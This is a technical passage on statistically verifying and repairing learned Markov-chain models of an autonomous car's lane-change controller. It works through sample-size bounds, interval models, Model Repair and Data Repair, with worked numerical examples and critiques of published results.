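If a controller satisfies a rule in exactly 99 percent of drives, it gets through n independent drives without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 299. So after 299 drives without a failure, an engineer can claim at least 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Deaths and injuries are far rarer than one in 100 drives, so showing that a vehicle is safe enough to avoid them takes much more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, estimates that it takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated 30 billion miles, which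 is within that range.

The test often rejects good controllers too. A controller that satisfies the three-step rule with probability 0.9983 has only a 61 percent chance of completing 299 drives without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 473 drives, and the same controller passes it 81 percent of the time. The engineer has to choose between these tests before seeing the results.

Estimating a probability takes more data than showing that it is above a bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compared ways of calculating how much. To get within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, the widely used Okamoto bound requires

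k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.0002

which is 18,445 runs. Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong, 0.05. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which works with the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701. Even an error of 0.01 would be too large here, because 0.9983 is only 0.0083 above the bound.

Budde and colleagues also warn against the confidence interval found in most textbooks, which relies on the normal distribution and fails most badly near zero and one, where safety probabilities usually lie. If 299 out of 299 drives succeed, the interval has zero width, as if the controller could never fail. They surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. Of the ten that could work towards a requested precision, only two had a default method that achieves the stated confidence level.

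The data are also spread unevenly across a chain's states. In 1,000 drives through the lane-change chain, cars make 1,000 moves out of S0 but only about 39 out of S3, including moves from S3 back to itself. Yet the S3 row determines how long a car can go without changing lane or slowing down.

A small error in an estimated probability can also grow when a car passes through the same state many times. For example, a car behind a truck might wait with probability 0.998 at each step, change lane with probability 0.001 and slow down with probability 0.001. It then leaves the waiting state by changing lane half the time. If the estimates are 0.0015 for changing lane and 0.0005 for slowing down, each is off by only 0.0005, but the chance of leaving by a lane change becomes 75 percent.

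### Intervals instead of single numbers

One remedy is to keep the uncertainty in the model. An interval Markov chain has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and a robust check finds the worst result possible within those limits. *Uncertain Models*, a page of the PRISM model checker's manual, gives two queries for such chains, one for the smallest possible probability of an event and one for the largest. To check that a rule holds with probability at least 0.99, the engineer needs the smallest.

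*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method. The method counts the transitions, as before, and divides an overall chance of error, say 5 percent, equally among all the transition probabilities. Each probability gets a confidence interval, for instance Clopper–Pearson, with its share of the error. With 95 percent confidence, all the true probabilities then lie in their intervals at once, so the worst case over these intervals is a valid lower bound for the real system. If no trace visited a state, each of its transitions gets the interval from zero to one.

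The lane-change chain has eleven transitions to estimate if the engineer already knows which ones are possible. The results below for the three-step rule assume 1,000 or 10,000 drives in the proportions of the table, each recorded until the car changed lane or slowed down.

| Drives | Estimate | Worst case, Okamoto | Worst case, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
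| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

With 1,000 drives, the estimate meets the 0.99 bound, but neither worst case does. Most of the difference comes from S3, where there are only about four stays in 39 moves, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of staying extends up to 0.31, about three times the estimate. With 10,000 drives, both worst cases meet the bound.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that a developer who starts with 1,000 drives, runs the check, and keeps collecting until the chain passes breaks the guarantee. A 95 percent interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Recalculating it after every batch and stopping when it looks good gives many chances to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier work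 on the problem.

They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the developer can stop sampling at any time. Their program also needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. The program must be able to restart the system and choose its actions, including unsafe ones, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

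Transitions that never appear in the traces are still a problem with intervals. Counting gives them a probability of zero, but Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite number of samples can rule out a sufficiently rare transition. The engineer has to know which transitions are possible, or at least that each possible transition has a probability of at least some known minimum. If that minimum is 0.001, it takes 2,995 departures from a state to rule out one particular unseen transition with 95 percent confidence. Cars in the lane-change chain visit S3 so rarely that observing that many departures from it would take about 78,000 drives.

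Whether an interval includes zero is especially important for liveness rules. If the interval for slowing down from S3 starts at zero, in the worst case the car stays in S3 forever, and the probability that it eventually slows down drops below one. If the interval starts at 0.0001, the car eventually slows down with probability one. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same distinction for every formula of linear temporal logic. When every interval either excludes zero or contains only zero, checking reduces to analyzing an ordinary MDP.

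Robust checks can be too pessimistic because they let each probability take its worst value independently. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this pessimism when several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and its chance of getting a command at any position depends on the reliability of both. Data from one position therefore narrows the intervals at all the others. In a lane-change model, the probabilities for moves to the left and to the right might both depend on one unknown, such as the share of drivers who let a car in. The engineer would need evidence for this shared dependence, because assuming it wrongly makes the intervals too narrow.

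### An early test on human drivers

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), published before the first TML paper, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues learned Markov chains with uncertain transition probabilities from people's driving and checked them against PCTL formulas. They recorded more than an hour of driving on four simulated courses. A camera tracked the drivers' arms, and a phone app prompted them to answer calls and messages to distract them.

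An algorithm sorted the recordings into 150 groups with similar road conditions and arm positions. Within each group, the researchers used the steering over the next 1.2 seconds to calculate where the car would end up at about 60 miles per hour, then found the share of paths that ended in the left lane, in the right lane or off the road. These shares became the transition probabilities of a chain for a stretch of road with a right turn and a left turn.

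Sadigh and colleagues then compared three versions of the chain. The version without uncertainty gave a much lower probability of leaving the road than the other two, and they concluded that such a model may be too optimistic for judging danger. The version with simple intervals gave much more pessimistic results. The third version, which they preferred, gave results in between. It allows every set of probabilities that makes the recorded counts nearly as likely as the best fit does. They used an algorithm from *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, which showed that the time needed to check such models doesn't have to grow exponentially with their size.

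Distracted drivers were more likely to leave the road than attentive ones, and an obstacle before the first turn raised this probability for all three drivers with reported results. Two of them often braked on this stretch, while the third rarely did.

The confidence levels in this study don't have their usual meaning, so its probabilities are not bounds with 95 percent confidence. At 95 percent, the simple interval runs from 0.95 to 1.05 times the observed share. The interval for a share of 0.40 is therefore 0.38 to 0.42 whether the share comes from ten paths or ten thousand, and an outcome that never occurred is assigned no uncertainty. The preferred version uses the counts, but in the formula as printed, a higher confidence level makes the set of allowed probabilities smaller. By the usual large-sample approximation, the set at 95 percent would contain the true probabilities less than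 one time in five. The comparison still shows that ignoring uncertainty makes a model look safer.

### What the states leave out

More drives make the estimates more precise, but they don't fix states that are too coarse. In the lane-change chain, a car 45 metres behind a truck and a car 10 metres behind it are both in S0, and both move left with probability 0.49. The chain cannot express the distance rule from the RSS example, because no state contains a distance or a speed.

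Coarse states can also distort the probabilities that the chain gives for rules it can express. Suppose that four out of five cars in S3 always slow down at their next move, and that the fifth slows down only half the time, perhaps because it is closing in too gradually for the controller to react. The average probability of staying in S3 at that move is 0.1, as in the table. But a car that has stayed once must be one of the slow reactors, so it stays again with probability 0.5. In the chain, the chance that a car has neither changed lane nor slowed down after ten steps is about one in six billion. With the two kinds of car, it is about one in 50,000.

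The eight published traces can't distinguish these cases because each ends after two moves. Even the three-step probability of 0.9983 therefore depends on a move that no trace contains. With longer traces, the engineer could test the assumption by measuring what fraction of the cars that stay in S3 for one move also stay for the next. If that fraction is far more than one in ten, the engineer needs to split S3 into two or more states.

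Splitting states quickly makes a model very large. Dividing distances up to 100 metres into steps of 1 metre and speeds up to 30 m/s into steps of 1 m/s gives 3,000 combinations. Adding a second vehicle's distance and speed, divided the same way, gives nine million. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) describes this problem for a model of a human driver on a two-lane motorway. The researchers kept only the time and the car's position along the road, speed, acceleration and lane. Finer states also leave less data for each state, so the intervals get wider.

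A grid adds its own error because two cars in the same cell can end up in different cells one step later. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin et al., 2021) studies a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using a grid of distances and speeds. Its basic model includes a transition to every cell that some car in the current cell could reach, and the checker uses the worst one. This makes the result conservative, but the large number of possible transitions makes the check slow.

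They made checking about ten times faster by assuming that a car is safer when it is further from the obstacle, and dropping transitions to cells that are safer than another possible cell. The result is guaranteed not to overestimate safety only if the assumption holds everywhere. In their simulations, the assumption held in most states but not all, and the model still didn't overestimate safety.

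### Whose driving the traces record

The lane-change traces come from a simulator, which can supply the thousands of drives that narrow intervals require. But the estimates then converge on the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those in real traffic. If the other drivers in the simulator always make room, the chain will contain very few abandoned lane changes.

Suppose on real roads a car gives up a move to the left and carries on as before with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, and a car in S3 stays there with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The probability of changing lane or slowing down within three steps is then 0.988, and the controller breaks the rule it satisfied in simulation. A million more simulated drives would only narrow the interval around 0.9983. To find the difference, the developer has to count the same transitions in real drives, and S3 needs the most attention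 because cars are rarely in it.

Traces can also come from a different policy, such as a human driver or an earlier version of the software. The lane-change chain mixes the controller's decisions with the reactions of traffic. The move from S0 to S1 is mostly a decision, while the move from S1 back to S3 may happen because another car has closed the gap. If the developer changes the controller, the old counts for its decisions no longer apply. An MDP separates the controller's decisions from the reactions of traffic, so counts of what happened after each action can remain useful under a new policy, as long as the states include whatever else affects the outcome.

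Recordings of an old policy are useful only for actions that policy took. If last year's software never moved right when the gap was below 30 metres, its recordings contain no information about what happens when a car does. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) calculates how many recorded steps are needed for estimates from such recordings, which depends on how thoroughly the old policy covered the possible states and actions. The same calculation gives bounds for evaluating a new policy from old recordings. A cautious driver produces few recordings of dangerous situations, so the intervals around the estimates are likely to be widest in the states where a safety rule is most likely to fail.

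## Changing the model's transition probabilities

When a learned chain violates its specification, the most direct remedy is Model Repair, which changes the probabilities of the controllable transitions as little as possible.

The toy chain is small enough to repair by hand. It breaks the rule that the car should eventually slow down with probability at most 0.6. Suppose the engineer leaves the probability of slowing down in each second at 0.5 and lets the repair move an amount v from carrying on (0.2) to changing lane (0.3). The probability x of eventually slowing down then satisfies

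x = 0.5 + (0.2 − v)x

which gives x = 0.5 / (0.8 + v). The cap of 0.6 requires v to be at least 0.033, so the smallest repair has the car carry on with probability 0.167 and change lane with probability 0.333.

The repair depends on which transitions are controllable. If all three probabilities may change, the smallest repair lowers the probability of slowing down to 0.482, raises that of changing lane to 0.321 and leaves that of carrying on almost unchanged at 0.197. The squared changes then add up to 0.0008 instead of 0.0022.

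### The optimisation problem

Bartocci and colleagues write the general problem with two tables of the same size. P holds the learned transition probabilities, and Z holds the changes. An entry of Z is zero if the repair may not touch that transition, and otherwise it is a combination of unknowns v₁, v₂ and so on. The repaired chain has the probabilities P + Z. The task is to choose the unknowns so that a cost g(v) is as small as possible and three conditions hold:

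- Each row of Z adds up to zero, so the probabilities out of each state still add up to one.
- The repaired chain satisfies the specification.
- A transition has probability zero after the repair exactly if it had probability zero before.

Model repair usually minimizes the sum of the squares of the unknowns. Weights can penalize some changes more than others. In the die example, Bartocci and colleagues weighted one coin's bias ten times as heavily as another's and obtained coins with different biases.

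The last condition means that a repair can make a transition rarer but can't remove it. If the learned chain contains any path to a collision, no repair of this kind can satisfy a rule that requires collisions to have probability zero. A repair also can't add an emergency stop that never occurred in the data. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) drops this condition and searches a family of chains with different transitions. SRI International's patent also lists splitting states and adding or removing transitions as possible repairs, but its worked examples for the car change only probabilities.

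### From a formula in logic to a formula in numbers

A numerical optimiser works with equations and inequalities and can't use a temporal-logic formula directly. Parametric model checking does the translation. It removes the states between the start and the target one at a time. When it removes a state s, it gives each pair of neighbours a and b a direct transition with probability

P(a,b) + P(a,s) · P(s,b) / (1 − P(s,s))

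The first term is the probability of going directly from a to b, and the second is the probability of going from a to b through s. The division accounts for cars that stay in s for any number of steps before leaving, because 1 + P(s,s) + P(s,s)² + … equals 1 / (1 − P(s,s)).

In the lane-change chain, removing S3 gives a car in S1 the same probability of slowing down as before:

0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.11

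The same step works when some entries contain unknowns. If an unknown affects the probability of staying in a state, it appears in a denominator, as in 0.5 / (0.8 + v) for the toy chain, and the result is a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another. If the rule limits the number of steps and the transition probabilities are polynomials, the calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so the result is a polynomial.

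The order in which the program removes states affects how long this takes. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) tests several ways of choosing the order and compares them with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Gaussian elimination did well in general, but removing states one by one was much faster on some models.

The optimiser then receives the cost function, the rational function with its threshold, and the requirement that every changed probability stay strictly between zero and one. Bartocci and colleagues used the parametric model checker PARAM and the optimiser Ipopt. Ghosh and colleagues used PRISM and AMPL, a language for passing optimisation problems to a solver.

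### Slowing down with probability above 0.8

The learned lane-change chain slows down with probability 0.1817. To raise this above 0.8, Ghosh and colleagues introduced two unknowns, p and q, and obtained the function

0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq

The placement of p and q in the table below reproduces this function exactly. The last column uses the published solution, p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601.

| Transition | Learned | With unknowns | Repaired |
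|---|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1, start moving left | 0.49 | 0.49 − p | 0.129 |
| S0 to S2, start moving right | 0.49 | 0.49 − p | 0.129 |
| S0 to S3, same lane and speed | 0.02 | 0.02 + 2p | 0.742 |
| S1 to S5, complete the move left | 0.89 | 0.89 − q | 0.830 |
| S1 to S4, give up and slow down | 0.10 | 0.10 + q | 0.160 |
| S2 to S6, complete the move right | 0.78 | 0.78 − q | 0.720 |
| S2 to S4, give up and slow down | 0.20 | 0.20 + q | 0.260 |

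After the removal of S3, the probability of slowing down is

(0.49 − p)(0.11 + q) + (0.49 − p)(0.22 + q) + 0.02 + 2p

and multiplying this out gives the published function.

Ghosh and colleagues minimised p² + q². Up to rounding, their solution matches the exact minimum, which lies near p = 0.36095 and q = 0.06011. But their rounded values give a probability of 0.79992, which breaks the rule. The exact minimum gives a probability of exactly 0.8, so even a tiny rounding error can push the result below that threshold. The exact minimum would also fail, because the rule requires a probability above 0.8.

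Setting a slightly higher target solves this problem. With a target of 0.81, the solution is p = 0.3678 and q = 0.0578, and these rounded values give 0.81005. The margin has little downside and leaves some room for errors in the learned probabilities. The engineer should then run the model checker again on the exact numbers that will go into the controller.

Which change is smallest also depends on how the engineer measures size. The unknown p changes three entries of the table, by −p, −p and 2p, so it adds 6p² to the sum of squared changes. The unknown q changes four entries and adds 4q². Minimising 6p² + 4q² gives p = 0.354 and q = 0.098, which is a noticeably different controller.

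Oddly, the repair raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.74 that the car's first move is to stay in its lane at its old speed. This is an easy way to satisfy the rule, because a car in S3 always slows down eventually, but it delays the reaction to the slow vehicle. The probability of changing lane or slowing down within two steps falls from 0.983 to 0.922. The probability of doing so within three steps falls from 0.998 to 0.992, so the chain still satisfies the three-step rule, but only just, since the bound is 0.99.

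An engineer who wants a prompt reaction has to add it as another constraint. The probability that the car has done neither after two steps is 0.0167 + 0.17p. Requiring a reaction within two steps with probability at least 0.98 therefore limits p to 0.019, and q has to rise to 0.62. This nearly triples p² + q², from 0.134 to 0.388. The car now satisfies both rules, but it starts almost as many lane changes as before and gives up 72 percent of those to the left and 82 percent of those to the right, which would make it unpleasant to drive behind.

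The repair also raises the number of moves out of S3 in 1,000 drives from about 39 to about 830. The two-step and three-step results now depend mainly on the 0.9 probability of slowing down from S3, which is the least reliable part of the model because it came from very few moves in the data. Those moves may also have happened in unusual conditions, such as traffic blocking both neighbouring lanes, whereas the repaired controller would enter S3 in ordinary traffic as well.

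### Slowing down with probability below 0.1

Ghosh and colleagues report that the opposite rule, a probability below 0.1, is infeasible with p and q. Their own function contradicts this. With p = 0 and q = −0.09, it gives

0.1817 − 0.98 × 0.09 = 0.0935

and all the probabilities are valid. A car moving left gives up and slows down with probability 0.01 instead of 0.10, and a car moving right does so with probability 0.11 instead of 0.20.

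The "infeasible" result must therefore come from extra limits on p and q, or from the solver. SRI International's patent gives a narrower account, in which the search found no solution close to the original model but succeeded once the researchers added more unknowns. But a single limit on the size of p and q can't explain both results, because the repair for the other rule changed p by 0.36 and this one needs a change of only 0.09. Perhaps the solver was restricted to nonnegative values of p and q. In that case the function can't fall below 0.1817, and "infeasible" is correct for the problem the solver was given.

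This function is simple enough for an engineer to work out which caps are actually impossible. Valid probabilities require p to lie between −0.01 and 0.49 and q between −0.10 and 0.78. Within those limits the function rises whenever p or q rises, so its lowest value is 0.065, at p = −0.01 and q = −0.10. A cap below 0.065 is therefore impossible, but a cap of 0.1 is achievable.

Bartocci and colleagues give an example of a repair that really is impossible. Their chain has one unknown and reaches the target with probability

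(8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3)

This is lowest at v = 0, where it equals 2/3, so no value of v can satisfy a cap of 0.3. For larger problems, they propose a proof by Lagrange duality, which sets up a companion optimisation problem. If that problem has a solution of a certain kind, no repair exists.

A failed local search is no such proof, yet in TML it is enough to send the engineer on to Data Repair.

### How far the repaired chain can drift

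Bartocci and colleagues show that the repaired chain is ε-bisimilar to the original, where ε is the largest change to any transition probability. Roughly, the two chains match to within ε at each step. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the probability of any path changes by at most ε, but this bound holds only for a single step.

Suppose a car stays in its lane with probability 0.9 at each step, and a repair raises this by ε = 0.05 to 0.95. The probability of staying in lane for ten steps then rises from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, a change of 0.25. For a path of n steps, the correct limit on this change is nε, which is 0.5 here.

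The probability of an event without a time limit can change a lot even when ε is small. In the earlier example of a car waiting behind a truck, changes of 0.0005 in two probabilities raised the chance that the car would leave by changing lanes from 50 to 75 percent. So however small the repair, an engineer has to recheck every rule the chain satisfied before.

### What the controller can change

A repair is useful only if somebody can make the car behave like the repaired model. The first row of the lane-change chain mostly describes the controller's decisions, so the software can raise the probability of staying in lane from 0.02 to 0.74. It can also raise the probability of giving up a lane change, because a car can usually abandon one.

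Lowering that probability is harder. With q = −0.09, the car gives up one of every 100 moves to the left instead of ten. Suppose that in eight of those ten cases another car had closed the gap. The controller can't complete those moves safely, so q can't go below −0.02. The repair can then lower the probability of slowing down only to 0.145, so "infeasible" is the correct result for the rule with the 0.1 cap.

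If the engineer marks such a transition as controllable anyway, the optimiser returns a repair and the model checker confirms it. But the car drives as it did before, because the repair changed only the model's description of the traffic.

Bartocci and colleagues respect this distinction in their model of the attack on web addresses. The defender can choose how many port numbers its requests use, and using more makes an attacker's guesses less likely to succeed. The repair leaves the popularity of a web address and the number of other requests fixed, because the defender doesn't control them. It returns the smallest number of ports that keeps the attack's probability of success at or below 0.05, which is 47 in the largest model.

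*Abstract Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros, 2018) repairs a protocol in which a new computer on a network picks an address and asks whether another computer already uses it. The repair lowers the probability that a query goes unanswered from 0.99 to 0.58. Achieving this in practice would require a better network. The example is adequate as a test of speed, but the same kind of repair to a driving model would require other drivers to behave differently.

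A safer approach is to model the controller and its surroundings separately. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues did this for a robot that must cross a grid without entering certain squares. They modelled the grid as an MDP and repaired only the robot's strategy. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) includes uncontrollable parameters in the problem statement. For a car, the engineer could then look for decisions that satisfy the rule however the traffic might plausibly behave.

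Even a change to a real decision must also be made in the driving software. If the controller samples its manoeuvres from the table of probabilities, installing the new table is enough. If the chain only summarises how a neural network drives, the network keeps its old weights, and repairing them is a separate problem.

### Why decision processes need several problems

In an MDP, the probability of an event also depends on the policy. A cautious engineer checks the worst policy, but a repair can change which policy is worst.

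Suppose a car may overtake on the left or on the right, and the engineer can adjust a setting v. Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.6 + v on the left and 0.7 − v on the right. The rule requires a success probability of at least 0.62 whichever side the planner picks. If v is below 0.05, the left is the worse side, and the smallest repair is v = 0.02. If v is at least 0.05, the right is no better than the left, and the smallest repair is v = 0.05. The engineer chooses the smaller of the two repairs, 0.02. No value of v can guarantee a success probability above 0.65, where the two sides are equal.

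*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which the probability is a piecewise function of the parameters and each piece covers a region where one policy is optimal. SRI International's method divides the parameter space into boxes, solves one optimisation problem for each box, and combines the results. The borders between regions are generally curved, so boxes can only approximate them. The number of policies also grows quickly with the number of states. An MDP with eleven states and three actions in each, about the size of the overtaking example, has 3¹¹ = 177,147 policies that depend only on the current state.

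Ghosh and colleagues repaired an MDP for a network of nine wireless sensors that pass messages to a base station. The rule limited the expected number of attempts needed to get a message across the network. The learned model satisfied a limit of 100 attempts but not 40. Lowering the probability of ignoring a message, by 0.045 for some sensors and 0.04 for the others, brought the expected number of attempts below 40. For a limit of 19, the solver again reported that the problem was infeasible.

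Chi and colleagues sample parameter values, check the model at each one under the optimal policy for that value, and fit a single polynomial to the results, which avoids finding the separate pieces. With a chosen level of confidence, the polynomial is accurate to within a known margin for all but a small share of the parameter values. An optimiser could still return one of the exceptions, so the repaired model also needs an ordinary check.

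### How hard the search is

*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys how hard it is to decide whether any permitted values of the unknowns satisfy the rule. If the rule requires a probability of at least or at most some bound, this is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), this holds even for chains without loops. Problems that can be reduced to solving such a system form a class called the existential theory of the reals, which contains every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the rule requires a probability strictly above or below the bound, the question is at least NP-hard.

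The difficulty comes from the number of unknowns, particularly when one unknown affects several states, because a higher value may help in one state and hurt in another. If the number of unknowns is fixed, as with p and q, the time needed to solve the problem for a Markov chain grows only polynomially with the size of the chain.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Bartocci and colleagues needed less than half a second for a ten-state version of their web-address model, but almost nine hours for a version with 14,992 states. Nearly all of the increase came from computing the rational function, while the optimisation time hardly grew.

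The optimisers search locally, usually starting from the unrepaired model, so they may settle on a local optimum and miss a much smaller repair elsewhere. With two unknowns, an engineer can plot the function to check for this. With more than two, Bartocci and colleagues suggest a solver that searches the whole permitted range by intervals, which is possible because every unknown has limits.

### Repairing one state at a time

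Pathak and colleagues avoid the rational function with a method for rules that cap the probability of reaching a bad state. A model checker first computes this probability from every state. The method then picks one state and moves some probability from its more dangerous successors to its less dangerous ones. It repeats both steps until the chain satisfies the rule.

This method can be applied to the lane-change chain by treating slowing down as the event to avoid and letting each row change independently. The most likely path to slowing down goes through S2, the move to the right, so a greedy repair could begin there. Moving 0.17 of probability from "give up and slow down" to "complete the move" reduces the overall probability of slowing down from 0.182 to 0.098, which satisfies the cap of 0.1. The squared changes add up to 0.058, compared with 0.032 for the repair with q = −0.09. Pathak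 and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest repair.

The paper claims that its method stops short of the cap only if it has reached the lowest possible probability. This is true if each unknown belongs to a single state, but the method can stop too early when states share an unknown. Suppose a setting x controls how boldly a car drives. The car starts to overtake with probability x, and once it is alongside the other vehicle, it hesitates dangerously with probability 1 − x. The probability of danger is x(1 − x), or 0.25 at x = 0.5. Raising x makes the car start to overtake more often, and lowering it makes the car hesitate more often. The method accepts only changes that improve every state they affect, so it stops at 0.25, the worst possible value, even though x = 0.9 would give 0.09.

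The method is fast, however. Pathak and colleagues repaired a model of an anonymous communication protocol with 6.5 million states in under twelve minutes. The probability they set out to reduce fell from 0.589 to 0.332, close to the target of 0.323. On the largest robot grid, which had more than a million states, the probability of entering a forbidden square fell from 0.105 to 0.036, still far above the target of 0.001. Rechecking the model after each round of changes took most of the computing time on the grids.

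### Merging states before the repair

Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros first make the model smaller by merging states into groups and recording the lowest and highest probability for each transition between groups. The optimiser repairs this smaller model, and the program applies the changes to the original states and checks the result. If the repair fails, the program splits some groups and tries again.

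They compared this with applying the same algorithm to the full chain. In the table, the total change is the sum of the absolute changes to all transition probabilities.

| Model | States | Time, full chain | Time, merged | Total change, full chain | Total change, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game | 3,843 | 8 h 30 min | 0.1 s | 231 | 323 |
| Address protocol | 3,203 | 2 h 36 min | 0.2 s | 58 | 2,625 |
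| Message protocol | 4,804 | 12 h 20 min | 0.2 s | 269 | 269 |
| Gambler's ruin | 3,521 | 8 h 3 min | 45 min | 31 | 103 |

Merging users discards no useful distinction in the message protocol, because they all behave alike, but merging makes the address protocol's repair about 46 times as large. Driving models are likely to have the same problem if a group contains both cars that need a different decision and cars that don't. For example, making every car within 50 metres of a truck brake harder may satisfy the rule, but it changes far more of the learned behaviour than necessary. The program can keep splitting groups to find smaller repairs for as long as the engineer is willing to wait.

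### Following the gradient

Jansen and colleagues report that the field has progressed from models with a handful of unknowns to models with millions of states and thousands of unknowns. The largest problems need methods that give up some guarantees. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) reports that tools which guarantee a global optimum rarely handle more than dozens of unknowns. For models with more unknowns, researchers mostly use gradient methods, which repeatedly change all the unknowns a little in the direction that improves the result fastest.

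Computing this direction exactly requires solving a system of equations with one equation per state. Gall and colleagues instead estimate it from simulated runs. For each run, they add up how sensitive the logarithm of each transition probability is to each unknown, then multiply the sum by the run's final reward. The average over many runs approaches the true gradient, and the program never needs to store the whole chain.

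On artificial chains with about 260,000 states and 100 unknowns, computing an exact gradient took more than 200 seconds. The estimate took much less time and, with a million runs, pointed in almost exactly the same direction. In tests with 5,000 states and a limit of 100 seconds, the exact methods completed only a few steps and barely improved the result. Rough estimates from ten or 100 runs made the fastest early progress because they allowed hundreds of steps. Standard optimisers from machine learning failed within seconds because they pushed the unknowns outside the range where the probabilities are valid. Gall and colleagues therefore used versions that force the unknowns back into that range.

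Their program maximises a reward rather than finding the smallest change that satisfies a rule. To use it for Model Repair, an engineer would have to include a penalty for changes in the reward and check the finished model separately. Estimates from simulated runs can also miss rare events. If the unrepaired controller causes a collision once in ten million runs, a sample of 100,000 runs has about a one percent chance of containing a collision. Without one, the estimate gives the optimiser no indication of which probabilities to change.

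## Changing or selecting the training data

The 2018 version of TML uses Data Repair when repairing the model or the reward has failed. Data Repair makes the smallest permitted change to the recorded drives that lets a newly trained model satisfy the specification.

### Two nested problems

Ghosh and colleagues write Data Repair as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit a given data set. The outer problem searches over data sets:

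minimise effort(D, D′) such that train(D′) satisfies φ

D is the original data, D′ is the altered data, and φ is the specification. Each candidate D′ needs its own training run before anyone can check whether the resulting model satisfies φ.

The worked examples only drop data. Each trace gets a keep-weight p, which is 1 if the trace stays and 0 if it goes. An engineer who trusts a trace can fix its weight at 1. The effort is the number of traces minus the sum of the squared keep-weights, so with weights of 0 and 1 it is simply the number of dropped traces. The solver may also use fractions, but the squares make them expensive. Halving two traces costs 1.5, while dropping one of them and keeping the other costs 1. (In the patent, the final form of this objective has the wrong sign and would reward dropping as much as possible. The 2018 paper has it the right way round.)

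For a Markov chain, the inner problem has an exact solution, because training is just counting. A keep-weight multiplies the count of its trace, so the learned probability of a move is

(weighted count of traces that make the move) / (weighted count of traces that leave the state)

Both counts are sums of terms containing keep-weights, so the probability is a rational function of the keep-weights. Parametric model checking only adds, multiplies and divides such functions, so its result is also a rational function. The two nested problems then become one problem of the kind Model Repair solves, with the keep-weights as the unknowns.

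Deep networks have no such formula. Their parameters come from a long numerical search in which each example's effect depends on all the others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAD* that finding the best subset of driving data exactly would mean retraining and testing the network for every possible subset. They choose a quarter of 208,413 synthetic drives, and the number of possible subsets of that size has about 51,000 digits. Trained networks are also hard to check, because a model checker such as PRISM cannot be run on them directly as it can on a small table of probabilities.

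### Eight traces

SRI International demonstrates Data Repair on the rule that the lane-change car should slow down with probability below 0.1. Its first attempt at Model Repair had failed on this rule. The data are eight weighted traces, and the last column shows the keep-weights the solver returned.

| Trace | What the car did | Weight | Keep-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, S1, S5 | moved left | 87.22 | 1 |
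| S0, S1, S4 | started left, gave up and slowed down | 98 | 0.18 |
| S0, S1, S3 | started left, gave up and kept its speed | 0.98 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S2, S6 | moved right | 76.44 | 1 |
| S0, S2, S4 | started right, gave up and slowed down | 19.6 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S2, S3 | started right, gave up and kept its speed | 1.96 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S3, S4 | stayed in lane, then slowed down | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S3, S3 | stayed in lane at the same speed | 0.2 | 1 |

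The keep-weights, from top to bottom, are p₀ to p₇, and W is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by its keep-weight. The car starts to move left with probability (87.22p₀ + 98p₁ + 0.98p₂) / W. Once it has started, it abandons the move and slows down with probability 98p₁ / (87.22p₀ + 98p₁ + 0.98p₂). Multiplying the two probabilities cancels the sum in parentheses, so the car does both with probability 98p₁ / W.

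The other ways of slowing down work out in the same way. Traces that end in S3 count as well, because a car in S3 slows down sooner or later. Multiplying everything by 50 gives the published formula, N / (N + 4361p₀ + 3822p₃), where

N = 4900p₁ + 49p₂ + 980p₄ + 98p₅ + 90p₆ + 10p₇

With every trace kept, this is 6127/14310, or 0.43. With the published keep-weights it is 0.098, which satisfies the rule.

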